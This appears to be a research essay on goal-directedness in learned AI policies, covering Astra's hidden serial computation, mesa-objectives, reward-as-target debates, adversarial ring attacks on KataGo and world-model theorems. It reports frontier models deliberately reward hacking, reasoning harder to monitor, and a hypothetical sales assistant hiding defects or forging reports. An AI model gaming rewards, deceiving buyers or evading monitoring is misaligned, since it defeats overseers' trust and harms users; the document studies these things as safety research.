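Pachocki's statement could describe a network that loops a few times, or an ordinary network with up to twice as many layers. He didn't specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer, and a shared cache would make those very different. Redwood Research, relying on press reports and Pachocki's statement, thought Astra might be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. In its safety report, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but the cause is unclear.

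An independent tester tried to measure Astra's hidden serial computation directly. The test gave models long random sequences of calculations on four variables, such as subtracting d from b and then dividing the result by a. The model had to reply with only the final value of one variable, and the tester confirmed that it had used no reasoning tokens. At a 50 per cent success rate, Astra handled sequences about four times as long as those handled by GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as those handled by GPT-4.

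The tester later warned that Astra could sometimes use statistical shortcuts to predict the result without doing every step. Repeated division, for instance, makes some final values much more likely than others. Two new versions of the test, one of which only swapped variables, avoided the most obvious shortcuts by using only operations that can produce any value. All the models did worse on these versions, but Astra still handled sequences about three times as long as the others could.

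This lead does not prove that Astra is three times as deep. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, so it can handle twice as many with only one more round of computation. Training can also leave much of a network's depth unused, as it did in the star-graph experiments. Astra may therefore be making better use of the layers it has.

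## Whether a policy that does not search can pursue outcomes

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which two programs play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches the possible continuations with minimax, and the other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The program that searches seems more goal-directed, but both make the same moves, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play.

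When people say that a system has a goal, they may mean any of three things:

- Its behaviour reliably brings about some outcome.
- It contains a representation of that outcome.
- It chooses actions by comparing the outcomes it predicts for them.

The table reliably avoids defeat, but it contains only moves and doesn't represent won or lost games. Leela's policy network represents later moves, yet in thousands of puzzles it represented the winning line and played a different move. A planner with a bad model compares outcomes but may still fail to bring about the one it scores highest.

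### Objectives inferred from behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve its *behavioural objective*. They define it as whatever would be recovered by perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, a technique that infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but it may be only "behave like a bottle cap", which scores 1 for whatever the cap does and 0 for anything else. The *mesa-objective* is the objective that a learned optimizer uses to score options during its search, so a network that does not search has none.

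Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. The agent then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It might go to the blue doors, go to the red objects or fail altogether. They use the example to show how a learned optimizer can end up with the wrong mesa-objective, but a simple rule, such as turning towards the largest red patch and walking forward, could produce much the same behaviour. If a wall were in the way, a planner would go round it, but an agent following the rule would get stuck.

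Hubinger and colleagues worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and consider this reasonable. But they admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. It would not be sufficient if, for example, a network searched but scored outcomes by different standards in different situations.

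Shah gives an example that suggests a policy can pursue outcomes without search. An agent can get through any maze with no free-standing walls by keeping its right hand on the wall. It has no map and never looks ahead, but Shah still considers it somewhat goal-directed. In his view, a system is goal-directed to the extent that people can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. He thinks AlphaZero without its tree search is fairly goal-directed.

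### What reward reinforces

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that amortized agents do not optimize for reward when they act. They repeat and generalize behaviour that led to reward in the past. A basic update rule from model-free reinforcement learning shows the difference:

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s; θ), is the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely. The reward r and the step size α only set how far training moves the parameters in that direction. When the trained policy acts, it takes the state s as input and does not use r.

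Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, built a broader argument on this in 2022. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If none of those computations involved the button, the presses do not strengthen a tendency to seek button presses. Training does select for reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Turner therefore expected that trained agents would not usually pursue reward as their main goal.

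*Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between target states and success metrics. For the robot, a clean floor could be the target state that guides its actions, while the number of button presses is the success metric used to adjust its parameters. Once training ends, only the target state can still affect what the robot does.

The argument is weaker for language models. They are trained on text about reward and evaluation before reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen their existing reasoning about reward. Turner has since accepted this point. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how developers evaluate them, and deliberately take misaligned actions to get high reward.

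Turner distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a test from seeking reward for its own sake. An experimenter could tell them apart by offering a system a choice between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting the reward. In Turner's terms, a system that reliably chooses the reward is a reward optimizer, whether or not it runs a search.

### Millidge's safety predictions

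Millidge draws several predictions from his view that amortized agents mostly stay near what they learned. Engineers can control only the reward function of a planner with unlimited power, but an amortized agent also depends on its training data. If unsafe behaviour is improbable given that data, more computation should make the agent safer, because it will fit the data more closely. The main remaining danger is that the agent generalizes wrongly. Millidge also thinks a little extra data is much less likely to cause sudden jumps in ability.

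These predictions apply only while the agent remains amortized. Millidge notes that a search could form within a forward pass or across several, and he describes chain-of-thought prompting as eliciting a very basic form of planning. Language models now search at much greater length in their written reasoning, so the predictions are a poor guide to how the models behave when they have time to reason.

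A policy can also be unsafe even when its behaviour resembles past behaviour. The agent that heads for red objects is generalizing from behaviour that earned reward, and it could do so very competently.

### Whether a policy inherits the aim of a search

*When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a dispute between Turner and the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. One of gwern's main examples was AlphaZero, whose policy network stores the results of its search. Tree-search Go programs that are ahead tend to give up territory if this makes victory more certain, because their search counts wins and ignores the margin. A network that learns from those searches can make the same sacrifices without searching. In gwern's view, the network is a cache, and adding a cache to a procedure does not change the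 procedure's purpose.

Turner replied that AlphaZero's search relies on a learned value network, so the whole system might pursue something that only correlated with winning during training, such as capturing pieces. According to gwern, more search corrects such errors, because a large enough tree reaches the end of the game, where actual results replace the network's estimates.

A table of stored values can also encode a goal. If every Q(s, a) is exact, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value makes the same choices as a perfect planner. But each value combines the goal with how the world worked during training. An engineer can give a planner a new goal by replacing its reward function, whereas the table would need new values throughout.

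The dispute about AlphaZero depends on how much of a system's choice comes from real results at the end of the search and how much from learned estimates along the way. In theory, enough search removes the influence of the estimates, but experiments with another Go program show that even a very large search may not be enough.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play and chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, much like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called *adversaries*, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Each adversary could run KataGo's network to predict the program's replies but could not access the network's parameters.

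The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by adding a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary was trained against the protected version of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It also beats the original KataGo, even when KataGo searches extensively.

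| KataGo's simulations per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two results come from only 50 games each, but the adversary clearly wins more than half the time. The adversary is not a strong player in general, since it loses to human amateurs.

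For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. The search was comparing outcomes, but wherever a line stopped before the capture, it used a value network that rated a losing position as a win. More simulations helped, partly because the search reached the capture sooner, but even ten million were usually not enough to correct the error in time.

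A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move, so the weakness is not limited to one network.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where such an attack was under way. The adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer version that ran only 32 simulations per move. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network running 4,096 simulations per move.

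Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat them all:

- **Training on attack positions.** This was the developers' own method, which they continued to use. *Beyond the Board* reports that a new ring attack won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 simulations and 27 per cent with 65,536. Another adversary won 56 per cent against the May 2024 network with 65,536 simulations.
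- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation spent on the defended program, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo normally uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play at professional level instead, but it too lost to ring attacks.

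People find the variants of the ring attack about equally easy to defend against, and experienced players can quickly teach a beginner how. The networks learned to resist the variants they had encountered but did not generalize well to others. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that share its blind spots.

These results support Turner's point that learned estimates can dominate a search of practical size. They do not show that KataGo pursued anything other than winning, because its search was directed at winning and wrongly evaluated a losing position as a win. An observer who saw only its moves, however, might conclude that KataGo had a mistaken preference for building rings.

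### World models in agents with many goals

KataGo has one goal, so a policy could in principle store good moves for that goal and little else. A system that can pursue many goals has to contain more information about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can recover a model of its environment from its choices alone.

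Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and some route from every state to every other. The agent sees the complete state, does not choose at random, and takes its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the switch", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

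√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for a depth of 101 and 0.007 for a depth of 10,001.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. For example, a robot might face a door handle that works 70 per cent of the time. An observer gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. The robot presses either a red or a green button, then tries the handle ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the handle works at most k times, and if it pressed green, it succeeds if the handle works more than k times. It cannot change its bet after pressing a button.

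The handle has a 35 per cent chance of working at most six times and a 62 per cent chance of working at most seven times. A perfect agent therefore presses green when k is 6 or less and red when k is 7 or more. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer that the handle's reliability is between about 65 and 74 per cent, without seeing the handle used. Betting on more attempts narrows this range. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which widens it.

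Richens and colleagues derived a model of the environment from a policy and its goals. By comparison, planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models were fairly accurate on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The models improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

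The theorem does not cover agents that only need to bring about the next state. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that chooses optimally for such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, although randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

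A policy can encode a recoverable world model without searching. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose an enormous table listed the right action for every goal and history. An observer could work out the handle's reliability from the point where the entries change from green to red, yet looking up an action would involve no prediction or comparison. No real network could store such a table for a complex environment, so the network would have to compress the information, perhaps by storing a model and planning with it, or by using rules that share many parts.

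The theorem doesn't apply to a chess network that cannot accept other goals. It is more relevant to language models and robots that follow many different instructions. If such a system performs well enough on long tasks, its policy contains much of the knowledge that a planner would need. It could plan once it has time to write out its reasoning, even if it does not plan in a single forward pass.

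### Tests that tell the cases apart

Two systems that behave identically in familiar situations may behave differently when the situation changes. An experimenter can test for this by altering one thing and seeing whether a system's choices adjust without further training.

| Change | Fixed policy for one goal | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome loses its value | Same choice as before | Chooses another outcome |
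| An action now leads somewhere else | Same choice as before | Chooses another route once its model includes the change |
| The system has more time | Same choice as before | Usually chooses better |

As in the devaluation tests on rats that Drummond and Niv (2024) describe, the system must not experience the new rewards during the test.

Passing one test isn't conclusive. A policy that takes instructions as input may switch to a new goal because it was trained on many goals, so the experimenter should test it on combinations of goals and situations that were absent from training. A system that uses the successor representation can also adjust to a changed reward without searching. Extra time can help a network that runs several slow rules without comparing outcomes.

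A planner can also fail to adapt to a new goal. If an experimenter changed the goal of KataGo's search to losing, its value network would still rate positions by the chance of winning. The search could adapt only on lines that reached the end of the game, so in the opening it would look like a fixed policy with the old goal.

Intervening on a network's activations can resolve some of these ambiguities. To show that the network compares outcomes, researchers would have to find predictions for several options in it and show that changing one option's score changes the choice.

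### Goals over outcomes and rules of conduct

A goal over outcomes ranks the situations an agent could bring about. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner described maximizing over outcomes as considering a range of outcomes the AI could bring about and working out which is best. A rule of conduct, such as "tell buyers about known defects", applies to actions directly and requires no such comparison.

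Like a planner, an amortized policy may have goals and not only rules of conduct. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant with a reward for each completed sale. If hiding defects leads to more sales, the assistant may learn to hide them, and may continue to do so without ever predicting a buyer's reaction. This behavior has the form of a rule of conduct, but the assistant learned it because it increased sales. The assistant might even hide a scratch from a buyer who has said that scratches don't matter, where a planner would predict no benefit from hiding it.

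Conversely, a planner can follow rules of conduct. Its designers could make it discard every plan that involves deceiving a buyer and compare only the rest. The restriction would work only as well as the planner recognizes deception, and if that recognition is learned, it may have blind spots like KataGo's.

A system's lack of search is therefore no evidence that it behaves acceptably or that its behaviour serves no outcome, though it does make some kinds of behaviour less likely. An assistant that relies only on its policy can hide defects in ways that resemble those that worked in training. It cannot trace consequences to work out that a forged inspection report would secure the sale, so it would forge one only if its learned rules happened to generalize that far. The same assistant can trace those consequences if it is able to reason in writing before it replies.
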